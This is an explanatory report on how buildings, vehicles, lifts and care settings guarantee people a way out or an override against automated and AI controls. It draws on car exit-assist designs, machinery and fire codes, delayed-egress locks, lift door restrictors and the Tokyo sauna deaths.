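# Guaranteed human exits and overrides in buildings, vehicles and care settings run by AI

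## What counts as a guaranteed exit or override

A guaranteed exit is a way out that the person inside can use without permission from a controller, human or automated. "Override" is a broader term for any human action that takes effect even when the automated system has decided otherwise. Both matter more as software takes over doors, vehicles and heating, because software can block a person's request in a way that a plain latch cannot. Engineers and regulators have written rules about such controls for decades, usually one industry at a time and mostly before anyone considered using AI to control locks.

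When the rear radar of a parked Volvo detects a cyclist coming up from behind, a light appears in the door mirror. If a passenger then starts to open the door, the car sounds a warning and may briefly hold the door shut. The passenger can override this by pulling the inner handle firmly twice, with a long pull each time, according to Volvo Cars' *Interventions and warnings when exiting the vehicle*, a page of the owner's manual. Volvo Cars asks people to wait until it is safe and leaves that judgement to them. It has some reason to, since the radar only detects objects approaching at 9 to 140 km/h.

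Other carmakers have built much the same function but set different conditions for overriding it. Tesla's version, as Notebookcheck describes it, keeps the door shut on the first press of the button. In Kia's *Door opening prevention assist*, a power sliding door stays shut when another vehicle approaches but opens if the driver presses again within ten seconds, which counts as proof that the driver has looked. Hyundai is stricter when the electronic child lock is on. According to its *Safe Exit Assist operation*, if a vehicle is then approaching from behind, the rear doors will not unlock even if the driver presses the unlock button. The driver gets a message to check the blind spot and try again.

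All of these designs guard against a real risk of collision with a cyclist. They differ in what happens when the person inside wants to get out anyway, perhaps because the car is filling with smoke and staying inside is more dangerous.

### Four powers that do different jobs

A person in a building, vehicle or care setting run by AI might need to leave, stop a machine, call for help, or have somebody outside let them out. A system can provide one of these abilities without the others.

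The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, treats exits and overrides separately, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) from Pilz, which makes safety equipment for factories. The exit from an operator's cabin must allow rapid evacuation, with an emergency exit in a different direction where applicable. Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. Where people have to go inside a machine to run or clean it, the openings must be large enough for rescue equipment.

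The most telling clause, on being trapped, requires manufacturers to prevent a person from being enclosed in the machine or, "if that is impossible", to provide a means of summoning help. Putting prevention first makes sense, because somebody who can only press an alarm button relies on another person to answer, believe them and arrive in time.

The other powers also have gaps. Stopping a robot does not unlock the gate of the cage around it, and a person who has passed out cannot use a handle on the inside. Fortress Safety, which makes machine interlocks, gives the example of an operator who collapses deep inside a production line, far from the gate they entered through. Rescuers then have to get in through a different locked gate, which they can do only if it has a release on the outside.

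### Locks, interlocks and releases

A few terms recur wherever people have argued about exits, and they are easy to mix up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A human action that takes effect even though the automated system has decided otherwise | Two long pulls on the Volvo's inner handle |
| Conditional override | An override that works only once a stated physical condition is met | A door release that works only while the vehicle stands still |
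| Interlock | A device that prevents one action until another condition holds | A microwave oven that will not heat with its door open |
| Mechanical release | A handle, lever or cable that opens a door by hand force alone, without electricity or software | A push bar that draws back the latch of an exit door |
| Fail-safe lock | A lock that releases when it loses power | An electromagnet that holds a door only while current flows |
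| Fail-secure lock | A lock that stays locked against entry when it loses power | An electric catch in the door frame that needs current to let the door open from outside |

The last pair of terms, "fail-safe" and "fail-secure", causes the most confusion. Both typically describe the outside of the door, the side with the key or card reader, according to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a page on a door hardware website. Most locks of either kind let people out freely at all times, although "fail-secure" sounds like a lock that will shut people in during a power cut. The page also calls it a common misconception that every exit door needs a fail-safe lock.

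An exit door with a fail-secure electric strike can still let people out during a power cut. The strike is a catch in the door frame that holds the door's spring latch. When someone outside presents a valid card to the reader, current releases the strike and the door opens with the latch still extended. Without power, the strike stays locked and nobody can get in. People inside can still leave because pushing the bar on the door retracts the latch from the strike (iDigHardware, 2023).

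The same logic applies to push bars with a motor or solenoid that can pull the latch back electrically. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, classes this hardware as fail-secure because the latch stays extended without power, but notes that the bar still allows free exit.

The labels "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe what a lock does when the power goes out, but software can refuse to open a door while the power is on. An electromagnetic lock is fail-safe, yet while current flows it holds the door shut from both sides, and someone inside can't leave until the current is cut. If the only way to cut it is through a request to the software, a fail-safe lock can trap a person, while a fail-secure door with a push bar cannot. The test for a guaranteed exit is whether the inside handle moves the latch itself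 or only signals a controller to move it.

### The emergency stop

Manufacturers have long had to plan for people overruling machines, and the clearest rules are in two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Neither was written for car doors or fire exits, but both are useful here because they solve a similar problem.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times, and it "shall override all other functions and operations in all operating modes". An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) also ranked the emergency stop above every other function.

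A less famous clause, which may matter more for automated systems, requires designers to build the stop so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer has to make sure in advance that stopping creates no new hazard, so that a frightened worker doesn't have to work out whether it will make things worse. Designers use a risk assessment to decide whether the machine should lose power at once or brake under power and lose it only after coming to rest. The person at the button therefore controls whether the machine stops, but the designer has already decided how. Most arguments about overriding software treat these two decisions as one.

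ISO does not require an emergency stop on hand-held machines or on any machine where it would not reduce the risk. The stop may supplement guards and other safeguards but not replace them. One button may cover only part of a linked production line if halting the whole line would create new dangers or disrupt production unnecessarily. After a stop, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

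The emergency stop takes priority over all other controls on the machine, but ISO also forbids it from impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped persons. For example, if a gate needs power to open, stopping the machine by cutting all the power could trap someone inside.

The European Union's regulation keeps the same ranking and extends it to machines that learn. The selected operating mode overrides all others, "with the exception of the emergency stop". For machinery with what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour or logic, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The machine may not change its own settings, even while learning, where the change could be dangerous. This is about as close as machine law comes to a general right to overrule an AI system. It falls well short of a guaranteed exit because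 it does not specify who can make the correction, and the person shut inside may not have access.

### The escape release

ISO 14119, the other standard, deals with the gates and covers that keep people away from moving machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the current edition. An interlock on a gate keeps the machine from running until the gate is shut, and stops it if someone opens the gate. Some machines take so long to stop that a person could reach the moving parts first, so their gates also get a guard lock, which keeps them shut until the danger has passed.

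For a person outside, the lock is pure protection. For a colleague who was still inside when the gate closed, it is a trap. ISO (2013), the previous edition, defined three releases to deal with this:

- An escape release frees the lock by hand and without aids "from inside the safeguarded area to leave the area".
- An emergency release also works by hand and without aids, but from outside, for instance to free trapped people or fight a fire.
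- An auxiliary release works from outside with a tool or key when the lock has failed, and ISO warns that it is not suitable for escape or emergencies.

That warning disposes of a common excuse. A door that a technician can open with the right key does not have an emergency exit.

*The key to safety* (Lewis, 2014) lists what the standard required of an escape release. Rob Lewis ran Fortress Interlocks, which made these devices, and he was partly promoting an alternative to them, but the list is a plain account of the requirements. The release must be operated by hand and be easy to work from inside under any operating conditions. It must also act directly on the locking mechanism and send a stop command to the machine. Together, these requirements come very close to a guaranteed exit, because the person needs no permission, no software comes between the person's hand and the lock, and leaving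 stops the machine.

Not every gate needs an escape release. The earlier edition of ISO 14119 said only that extra releases "can be necessary" depending on the application, and Lewis, in *EN ISO 14119 and an alternative to escape release devices*, concludes that the risk assessment should cover whether somebody could become trapped. The 2024 edition is stricter. Pilz's *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025) reports that gates people can walk through should have suitable means of escape and emergency release. Pilz sells such equipment too, though it also helped to develop the new edition. Europe has since adopted the text without changes, according to the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025).

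Any of the three releases can open the way to a machine that is still moving, and Fortress Safety points out that designers sometimes forget the stopping time. This danger is a good reason to keep an escape handle out of reach from outside, but a weak one for omitting the handle, since the person who would use it is already inside with the machine.

For ordinary access, as opposed to escape, ISO's 2013 edition described two ways to protect people from hazardous movement. With conditional unlocking, the gate opens only after the movement has ended, so a person may have to wait a long time if the machine has no reason to stop. With unconditional unlocking, the operator can start to unlock the gate at any moment. Doing so orders the machine to stop, and the lock takes longer to open than the machine takes to become safe. Both designs keep people away from moving parts, but only the second lets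 a person make the machine safe by asking to enter. The same difference matters for a vehicle door that opens only when the vehicle is stationary, which restricts passengers severely if they can't make the vehicle stop and only mildly if they can.

### How a route out fails

The most obvious failure is having no route out. Hyundai's rear doors fail this way while the child lock is on and traffic keeps approaching, because the driver's unlock button has no effect. A gate with a guard lock and no escape release fails the same way.

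An exit may also exist but depend on the system that has failed, which is harder to spot on a drawing. An exit button wired through the same controller as the lock won't work if that controller crashes, and an electric door handle may stop working when the battery dies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one fault disables both a system and its backup. ISO's rule that the escape release act directly on the lock is meant to prevent this. The European Union's requirement that losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping addresses the same weakness less directly. The problem also arises when a program refuses a command and the override is just another message to that program, because the override then works only if the program accepts it.

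In the remaining kind of failure, the release works but the person cannot find it, does not recognise it or is not strong enough to use it. European Union rules require machine controls to be clearly visible and usable "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity", and require designers to allow for differences in people's size, strength and stamina. The Volvo gesture is a fair test of that standard. An owner who has read the manual knows about the two long pulls, but a guest in the back seat who pulls once and feels the door resist may well conclude that it is locked.

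Each of these failures needs its own remedy. Better labelling, for example, does not help someone open a door if the handle needs power and the battery is dead. Whether a person's choice should override the automation at all is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for a locked dementia ward than for a parked car. For fire doors, lifts, trains, cars, taxis, buildings and care units, designers and regulators need to decide which of the four powers should work regardless of the automation's safety assessment, and what physical condition, if any, should be allowed to delay them.

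## Fire exit doors and electronic locks

The strictest rules about exits apply to fire doors, and many were written after fires in which someone had locked the way out. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory, on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York, killed 146 people, most of them young immigrant women. On the ninth floor, flames soon cut off one staircase, and the door to the other was locked. Workers testified that the owners kept it locked at closing time so that everyone would leave past a watchman who checked their bags for stolen goods.

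Prosecutors charged the two owners with manslaughter. To convict, the jury had to find that they knew the door was locked at that moment, and it acquitted them. When escape depends on somebody unlocking a door in time, the people responsible may not know it is locked, and it is hard even afterwards to establish who should have unlocked it. A door that nobody can lock against the people inside avoids these problems.

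Free egress is the building-code rule that people must be able to leave at once, without a key, tool, special knowledge or permission. In 1913 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, set up a committee on escape from fire. Its work grew into the *Life Safety Code*, usually called NFPA 101. The other main American model code is the International Building Code (IBC). Neither has legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with changes.

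The rule has not stopped employers from locking doors. In 1991 a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people, some of them behind exits that the company had locked, partly to prevent theft.

### The rule for American workplaces

A US federal regulation from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, requires that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside "at all times without keys, tools, or special knowledge" (29 CFR 1910.36(d)). The door must also have no device or alarm whose failure could restrict emergency use of the route.

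While the second requirement deals with broken equipment, the first also covers equipment that works as designed. Suppose a building's software detects smoke in a stairwell and keeps the door to it locked to protect people. The employer has broken the rule even though nothing has failed, because "at all times" makes no exception for dangers the software detects.

The software might correctly detect smoke in a stairwell. OSHA deals with that danger by requiring most workplaces to have at least two exit routes, as far apart as practical, so that people who find one blocked by fire or smoke can use the other. A building system can help a great deal by telling people which stairwell is smoky, and it doesn't need to lock any doors to do so.

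OSHA allows an employer to lock an exit door from the inside only in mental, penal or correctional facilities. Even there, supervisors must be on duty continuously, and the employer must have a plan for getting people out in an emergency. Under this exception, the staff on duty must release occupants who can't let themselves out.

### How an electronic lock can comply

The simplest solution is a push bar like those described earlier, which lets people out without electricity. Free exit is harder to ensure with electromagnetic locks, so the codes specify several ways to cut their current. One is a switch inside the push bar or handle that cuts the current when a person presses it. The door works like an ordinary one for the person leaving, but they would be stuck if the switch failed, whereas a mechanical latch doesn't depend on a switch.

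A motion sensor above the door can also unlock it as somebody approaches. Sensors miss people, particularly anyone crawling under smoke or lying on the floor, so the IBC also requires a marked exit button within five feet (1.5 m) of the door. Pressing the button must interrupt power to the lock directly, independently of the other electronics, so the button works even if the access-control software has frozen. The door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds.

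These doors must also unlock without anyone touching them when the fire alarm goes off or when the lock or sensor loses power. This helps a crowd arriving in the dark.

### Delayed egress, second by second

Shops have good reason to object to free egress, because a thief can leave through a fire exit as easily as anyone else. To address this, the codes allow delayed egress locks, which open a fixed time, usually 15 seconds, after someone tries to leave. This is the main case in which an ordinary building may delay a capable adult who wants to leave. Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison* sets out the requirements. Its author, Lori Greene, works for the lock maker Allegion, which has an interest in such products, but the article is mostly a close comparison of code texts.

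Some shops have exit doors that open only after a delay, so a shopper in a hurry has to wait. The sign on such a door reads, "Push until alarm sounds. Door can be opened in 15 seconds."

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The shopper pushes. The lock must respond to a force of 15 pounds (about 67 newtons). |
| Within 3 seconds | The timer starts and an alarm sounds at the door. |
| 15 seconds after the timer starts | The lock releases. The shopper pushes again and the door opens. |
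| Afterwards | The door stays unlocked for people leaving until somebody resets the lock by hand. |

A person may have to wait up to 18 seconds for the door to unlock, including up to 3 seconds of pushing to start the 15-second timer. A local official can approve a 30-second timer instead. Until the 2015 edition, the IBC allowed only one second of pushing before the timer had to start. The current version allows a slightly longer wait, perhaps to avoid an alarm whenever someone leans on the door.

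Once the timer starts, nobody can stop it. iDigHardware's *Controlled Egress vs. Delayed Egress*, also by Greene, describes the sequence as "irreversible". A guard may use the 15 seconds to walk over and talk to the shopper, but may not extend them. The same limit would apply to a camera system that had identified the shopper as a thief. It could alert the guard and record the shopper's face, but the door would still open on time. The manual reset is also useful because it makes someone go to the door and find out why a person wanted to leave.

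The door must unlock immediately, without the delay, if the fire alarm or sprinklers activate or the lock loses power. The lock is legal only in a building with sprinklers or an approved smoke or heat detection system throughout. The codes don't specifically address whether a backup battery may keep the delay running after the mains supply fails, so local officials often have to decide. Greene advises against giving the lock its own battery, because the lock and the fire alarm could then stop working together properly.

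The two codes agree on most of this. Greene, in *Decoded*, a set of training slides comparing their 2021-era provisions, also covers the points on which they part:

| Point | International Building Code | NFPA 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lock is allowed | Most uses, but not high-hazard buildings. In assembly and school buildings, only secondary courtroom exits and classrooms with fewer than 50 occupants | Most buildings with low or ordinary hazard contents, but not the main entrance of an assembly building |
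| Fire signal that removes the delay | The fire alarm or sprinkler system | The sprinklers, no more than one heat detector, or no more than two smoke detectors |
| Release from a distance | A switch at the fire command centre or another approved place | Not required |
| Delayed doors along one route | Usually one. Hospitals and similar buildings may have two, with a combined delay of at most 30 seconds | No limit in most types of building |

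Two of these differences matter for automated buildings. NFPA 101 specifies the number of detectors, which limits how much evidence a system may require before it cancels the delay. A program might be more accurate if it waited for a third smoke detector, a camera image and a temperature trend, but people would be held at the door in the meantime. The IBC is safer on the number of locks. In most buildings, NFPA 101 does not prohibit two delayed doors in succession, so someone leaving could have to wait twice.

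A 15-second wait also seems to contradict OSHA's "at all times" requirement. OSHA gets around this by treating employers who meet the exit provisions of NFPA 101 as meeting its own. But fifteen seconds is a long time for a person running from an attacker, and a visitor who can't read the sign may give up after the first push and look for another door.

### Why detectors are not enough

Occupants should be able to unlock the doors themselves, even in a building with a good fire alarm that unlocks every door, because a detector only responds to what it was built to sense, in the place where it is installed. A smoke detector in a corridor won't respond to a gas leak, a violent colleague or a person having a panic attack. Even in a fire, the people next to the flames usually know about it first.

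In a delayed-egress lock, a detector can release the door immediately, while the occupant's push guarantees that it opens after the delay even if every detector misses the danger. The occupant doesn't have to explain the push or convince anyone that the danger is real. An AI system that recognised far more hazards than a smoke detector would improve the automatic release, but the manual one would still be needed because the system would miss some hazards, putting the person at the door at risk.

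The deaths of two customers in a private sauna in Tokyo in December 2025 show what can happen when people inside have no working way to release the door themselves. No AI was involved. Masanari Matsuda, 36, and his wife Yoko, 37, had booked a room at SaunaTiger, in the Akasaka district, on 15 December. After a fire, rescuers found them lying near the sauna door, and they were pronounced dead in hospital.

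According to Jiji Press' *Police Probe Tokyo Sauna Operator over Tragic Deaths 1 Week Ago* (2025), investigators found the L-shaped door handle on the floor. Without it, the door could not be opened. The glass was scratched, and Matsuda's hand had internal bleeding, apparently from hitting the door. The Independent reported that the handles on both sides had come off, so a rescuer would have had no handle to pull either.

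The emergency button failed for a different reason. It was supposed to alert a receiver in the office that showed which room needed help. The Japan News' *Fire at Tokyo sauna kills two; police believe emergency button malfunctioned* (2025) reported that investigators found the receiver switched off the day after the fire. The button's cover was broken and the button showed signs of use, so the couple may well have pressed a working button while the receiver was off. The facility's owner reportedly admitted to police that the system had not been on since he took over about two years earlier.

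A fire alarm outside the sauna unit did work. It sounded at 12:25 pm, according to The Independent, and an employee called the emergency services, but it was too late to save the couple. Police had two theories about a burned towel found inside: either the couple had wrapped it round a hot sauna stone to try to break the glass, or they had deliberately started a fire to set off the smoke sensor. If the second theory is right, the trapped couple had to create a hazard that the building's sensors could detect to get anyone's attention.

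These details come from investigative sources quoted in the press, and no court had tested them when the reports appeared. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Raid Luxury Sauna Operator over Customer Deaths* (2025) describes a search on 25 December on suspicion of professional negligence. It adds that the operator had replaced the doorknobs that year because they were cracked and loose, and that knobs on other sauna units in the building were also loose. The local health centre's several inspections had not covered door handles or emergency buttons.

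The case also complicates the preference for mechanical releases. The handle needed no electricity or software, but it still failed because it was made of wood and the room was hot and damp, and the latch could not open without it. An industry source told Jiji Press that sauna doors commonly open with a push. A door like that has no latch to release, so much less can go wrong.

In April 2026, Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency published a national survey of about 13,000 hotels and bathhouses with saunas in its sauna safety notice, *サウナ施設に係る衛生主管部局と連携した安全対策の徹底について* (2026). About 95% had doors that opened with a push from inside or otherwise posed no problem in an emergency, which left roughly 600 places without such a door. Emergency buzzers were less common, at 86% of bathhouses and 64% of hotels. National hygiene guidance called for buzzers in bathhouses but didn't mention them for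 hotels, and SaunaTiger operated under a hotel permit.

Minato, the Tokyo ward where the couple died, proposed stricter rules in September 2026. The bill, Minato City's *港区旅館業法施行条例及び港区公衆浴場法施行条例の一部を改正する条例* (2026), would require sauna doors to open easily from the inside and ban latches and any other device that might trap bathers. Operators would also have to install buzzers within easy reach, inspect them regularly and confirm that they work while the sauna is in use. Existing saunas would have until the end of March 2027 to fix their doors and until the end of September to fix their buzzers. The earlier deadline for doors puts escape before calling for help, as the European Union's machinery rules do.

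### Barricades in school classrooms

In emergencies other than fire, keeping a door shut is sometimes safest. American schools have argued about this since a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. Companies began selling barricade devices, such as steel bars that drop into the floor behind a classroom door or sleeves that clamp the door closer's arm. A teacher fits the device during an attack, and it holds the door far more firmly than an ordinary latch.

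Supporters include some parents, police officers and school boards. They point out that the devices are usually cheaper than new locks, and that many older classroom doors lock only with a key from the corridor, so a teacher has to step out towards the gunman to lock them. They also argue that shootings have killed many more American pupils in recent decades than school fires. Ohio's legislature agreed in 2015 and ordered the state's building board to permit such devices despite the board's objections.

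Fire officials answer that few people die in school fires partly because of free egress, so the low number of deaths is a poor reason to weaken that protection. A frightened substitute teacher or a seven-year-old may not know how to remove a bar, and an attacker can start a fire as well as shoot. An attacker or a bully can also use the bar to lock victims in. At Virginia Tech in 2007, the gunman chained the main doors of a building shut before killing 30 people inside it. A device that can't be opened from the corridor also keeps the police out.

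However, the supporters have a good point about alarms. During the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, gunfire set off the fire alarm and some students walked out into the corridors. A classroom lock that released for everyone whenever the alarm sounded would have let the gunman in.

Schools can avoid most of this conflict with locks that a teacher can secure from inside the room and that always open from inside with a turn of the handle. These locks keep an intruder out, and they don't have to release on the fire alarm because nobody inside is locked in. The Sandy Hook Advisory Commission, which Connecticut's governor appointed after the shooting, recommended in 2015 that classroom doors lock from the inside. Lock makers, who sell this hardware, have sided with the fire officials. The extra cost matters for a school with a hundred old doors.

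The codes now broadly follow this approach. Since its 2018 edition, the IBC has allowed classroom locks against intruders if people inside can still leave under the normal free-egress rules and someone outside can unlock the door with a key or other approved means. Schools may not modify panic bars, fire door hardware or door closers to install these locks. NFPA 101 has similar conditions and also expects schools to train staff in using the locks. For existing classroom doors, it allows two motions rather than one to open the door, such as turning back a bolt and then the handle.

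Most add-on barricades don't meet these conditions, usually because they take special knowledge to remove or can't be opened from outside, but states can still allow them. The codes are more lenient about locks meant to keep children from running off. Under the IBC, a classroom with fewer than 50 occupants may have a delayed-egress lock, which keeps the door shut for a set number of seconds and then releases it whether or not a teacher agrees.

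## Lifts that keep passengers in between floors

A lift that stops between floors can keep its passengers in until somebody comes for them, whereas a delayed-egress lock makes a person wait only seconds. The people who write lift codes intend this, for the passengers' own safety. Lifts are therefore the main counterexample to free egress, because they can confine capable adults who want to leave.

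### How a door restrictor works

A lift has two sets of doors. The car doors travel with the passengers, while the landing doors on each floor keep people out of the shaft. A door restrictor lets passengers pull the car doors open by hand only when the car is near a floor. The American lift code has required restrictors since about 1989. That code is now ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2023), which the United States and Canada share.

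Fire Engineering's *Restriction Devices on Elevator Car Doors*, a training article for firefighters, describes one manufacturer's version:

1. A steel bar stands upright near the edge of the car door, and a spring holds it out towards the shaft wall.
2. Two metal stops sit on the shaft side, one above the landing door and one at the bottom of it.
3. If the car is near a floor, the bar clears both stops and the door opens fully.
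4. If the car is anywhere else, the bar hits a stop after a few inches and the door jams.
5. A rescuer who has cut the power and forced the landing door pushes the bar back by a quarter of an inch (6 mm) and slides the car door open.

In Texas, a lift's doors may open no more than four inches (10 cm) when the car is outside the landing zone, which usually reaches 18 inches (46 cm) above and below the floor, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Elevator Door Restrictors Required Statewide* (2011). Passengers can let themselves out of a car that has stopped 30 cm below the lobby, but not one that has stopped a metre below, even if they can see the lobby floor through the gap.

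The restrictor depends only on where the car is, not on software or an estimate of danger, so pulling the doors apart is a conditional override. This override has a weakness in buildings with very high ceilings, where a stalled car may be far from any stop and passengers who open the doors find a blank wall.

### Falls into the shaft

A passenger who climbs down from a lift car stopped above a landing can slip and slide backwards into the shaft through the gap under the car. The climb can look easy because the nearest floor may be only a metre down.

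In December 2006, a 75-year-old man in Houston was stuck in a lift between floors in his block of flats. He and a building employee helped two of his grandchildren out through the partly open doors. When he tried to follow, he slipped into the gap and fell 12 storeys, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Five years later, Texas began shutting down passenger lifts without working door restrictors.

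A similar death occurred in Qiyang, Hunan province, China, on 10 June 2026. A lift with ten people aboard stopped between the first and second floors. A security guard opened the doors with a key that maintenance workers had left on the estate, according to Elephant News. One woman jumped down and dragged over a metal fire-equipment cabinet as a step for the others. The cabinet buckled when the next passenger, a 49-year-old woman surnamed Huang, stepped on it, and she fell about 20 metres. She died in hospital the next day.

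The guard had brought no ladder, and Huang's daughter told reporters he gave no warning about the drop. The building's managers said the passengers were agitated and the guard opened the doors to help them. The maintenance company told Jining News that a guard should calm the passengers and wait for technicians, and that normally only the safety manager may hold the key. The car was more than a metre above the floor, so a working restrictor should have kept the car doors nearly shut until someone released it from the landing, though this protects passengers only if that person knows about the gap.

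Another solution is to cover the gap with an apron, which New York City's lift rules define as a metal sheet that hangs from the car's sill across the full width of the doorway. From 1998, the Canadian province of Alberta required new lifts to have either restrictors or long aprons. The depth of the pit at the bottom of the shaft limits how long a fixed apron can be, so it won't cover every gap.

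There is little evidence on how many lives restrictors save. *Elevator Car Door Restrictors* (2021), a bulletin from Alberta's lift safety association, AEDARSA, reports no deaths or serious injuries in cars fitted with them, but also that inspectors had found a substantial number out of order. It gives no count of the falls before 1998. The argument for restrictors is mainly geometric, and it is hard to dispute.

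Roof hatches are for rescuers. The roof is surrounded by moving cables and machinery, people can fall from its edges, and the car might start again. In North America, the hatch typically opens only from above. European rules allow a hatch that opens from inside the car, but only with a special key. Firefighters also need a procedure for working on the roof, which Firehouse's *Rules and Tactical Checklist for Firefighters Performing an Elevator Rescue* (2026) covers.

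### The call that replaces the exit

Trapped passengers have to reach somebody who can free them. The standard advice, as given by China's National Emergency Broadcasting service, is to use the alarm, intercom or phone and wait, without forcing the doors or climbing out. In North America, if staff in the building don't answer a call from a lift within 45 seconds, the equipment must pass it to someone else. European rules require an automatic test at least every three days, which would soon have detected a dead receiver like the one at the Tokyo sauna.

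A deaf passenger cannot use a voice link, so since its 2018 edition the IBC has also required text and live video. These let an operator see into the car and exchange written messages with the person inside. Elsewhere, even a voice link may be optional, as the intercom is in Mitsubishi Electric's *Handling Malfunctions & Emergency Situations*, a page for customers in Vietnam.

Lift cars aren't airtight, though trapped people often fear running out of air. The European standard requires openings at the top and bottom of the car, which work without power. The openings at each end must have a total area of at least 1% of the car's floor area.

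Help usually comes fairly quickly where a city organises it. In the last quarter of 2022, rescuers in Nanjing freed 3,681 people in 2,033 entrapments. They took 10.3 minutes on average to arrive and another 4.9 to get people out, according to the Nanjing market regulator's *2022年四季度南京市电梯质量安全风险监测报告*. But averages show little about the worst waits. In Qiyang, the passengers called three times before the guard came. Li Zixuan (2026) reported in *女子被困电梯30分钟，获救时坠入电梯井身亡* that Huang's daughter put the wait at about ten minutes in one interview and about 30 in another.

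Trapped passengers are not always rescued. In early 2016, workers in Xi'an switched off a faulty lift without opening it to check that it was empty. About a month later, workers found a woman's body inside.

AI could help here. The China Elevator Association's voluntary standard, *Technical requirements of intelligent monitoring system for elevator operation safety* (2026), came into force in July 2026. It describes cameras that detect a person in a closed, motionless car. After a set time, such as two minutes, the system flags an entrapment for a second check. Once it has recognised an entrapment, it must start a call within three seconds. It can also detect someone lying on the floor or shouting for help. Passengers still have an alarm button, but the camera could save someone who has fainted and can't press it.

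### Firefighters' keys

In North American buildings, smoke detectors near the lifts, or a firefighter with a key, can trigger a recall during a fire. The cars no longer respond to the passengers' buttons. They travel without stopping to a set floor, usually the main entrance, and open their doors so that people can get out. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to another one. Overriding the passengers is sensible here because someone in a closed car might have pressed the button for the burning floor.

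A firefighter can then turn a second key inside the car and operate the lift, even though the building's controls have just taken it out of use as unsafe. The car no longer responds to calls from the landings, and its doors stay shut on arrival until the firefighter holds down the "open" button. If the firefighter lets go before the doors are fully open, they close again, so the crew can look through a narrow gap and retreat if they see flames.

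The override is assigned to a role because people in that role have training, breathing apparatus and a radio. But the key works for anyone who has it, including someone without the training, like the guard in Qiyang.

Recall doesn't help a car that has already stalled. In many American buildings, heat detectors also cut the lift's power before sprinklers wet the machinery. A car that hasn't reached the recall floor by then stops where it is, and its passengers need firefighters to find them.

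### When waiting is more dangerous

The advice to stay put assumes that the car is safer than the shaft, which is nearly always true, but a medical emergency can make waiting more dangerous. In July 2025, paramedics in West Vancouver were loading a patient with a serious heart attack when the lift doors repeatedly tried to close. Holding them back jammed the worn parts, according to Technical Safety BC's *Elevator Door Jammed During Medical Emergency*. Somebody then forced the doors shut, and they latched and wouldn't reopen. The patient and three paramedics were stuck until firefighters prised the doors apart with hydraulic tools, according to the regulator's *Incident Summary #II-1945272-2025*. The trouble began at a landing, where people should be able to open the doors by hand, so maintenance mattered more than the rule about restrictors.

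The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 is a harder case for the rule. Six men in a stalled lift in the north tower forced the car doors open, found a plasterboard wall and cut through it with a window cleaner's squeegee. They got out of the building minutes before it collapsed and would have died if they had waited in the lift.

That exception is difficult to build into a steel bar. Passengers in a stalled car seldom know how far they are from a floor or how deep the gap is, and many more of them are frightened than are stuck in a burning building. The restrictor is probably right on balance, but it gives the owner a duty to answer every call and send someone competent.

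### Cameras that stop electric bicycles

Some lifts in China now do not move when a camera detects an electric bicycle. If a lithium battery catches fire in a closed lift car, passengers have almost no time to escape. Shine's *Detection system keeps e-bikes out of elevators*, a 2021 report on one Shanghai estate's system, mentions an explosion that had just injured four adults and a five-month-old baby.

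Batteries can also cause deadly fires once they reach a flat. Yin Junling (2026), in *电动自行车“进楼入户”行为屡禁不止*, describes a fire in Nanjing in February 2024 that killed 15 people and injured 44 after a resident charged a modified battery indoors. Another fire, in Luxi in June 2026, killed six. Neither fire began in a lift, but a lift is a convenient place to stop a battery on its way upstairs. Beijing Daily reports that Beijing bans e-bikes and their batteries from lift cars and fines people who refuse to comply 500 to 1,000 yuan.

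The China Elevator Association describes such a system, in which a small computer checks the camera's pictures for e-bikes. When it recognises one, it plays a warning and operates a relay wired to the door-open button or to the light beams that detect people in the doorway. The lift responds as if somebody were holding the door, and the process should take no more than two seconds. A device from Guangdong Engineering Polytechnic keeps the doors open until the e-bike leaves, and then the lift returns to service.

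With this wiring, a mistake doesn't trap anyone, because the doors are open and the passengers can walk out. But in Nantong, where AI watches 52,000 lifts, the system shuts a lift down completely if it detects an e-bike or tampering with the camera, according to The Nanjinger's *Are E-Bike Fires in Homes a thing of the Past*. If that happened between floors, for instance because a child had covered the lens, the safety system itself would trap the passengers.

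If the camera mistakes a wheelchair for an e-bike and the lift won't move, a wheelchair user on the 15th floor can't leave the building, even though the doors stay open. Shine reported that the Shanghai system, which also uses a weight sensor, doesn't affect wheelchairs or pushchairs. Well-documented cases of wrongful refusal are hard to find, although poor lighting and partly hidden objects are known to cause false alarms.

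The association's standard specifies 95% precision, meaning that at least 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, and that the system should catch 95% of e-bikes. A system that meets the precision figure can fall below it when residents bring in fewer e-bikes. Suppose residents bring in 95 e-bikes a month and the camera also raises five false alarms. If residents learn to leave their bikes outside and bring in only five, the same five false alarms make up half of all alerts. In the standard's acceptance test, a tester wheels or rides an e-bike into the lift 20 times, from various angles. The test includes no wheelchairs or pushchairs, so it can show that the camera misses e-bikes, but false alarms would emerge only from later operating records.

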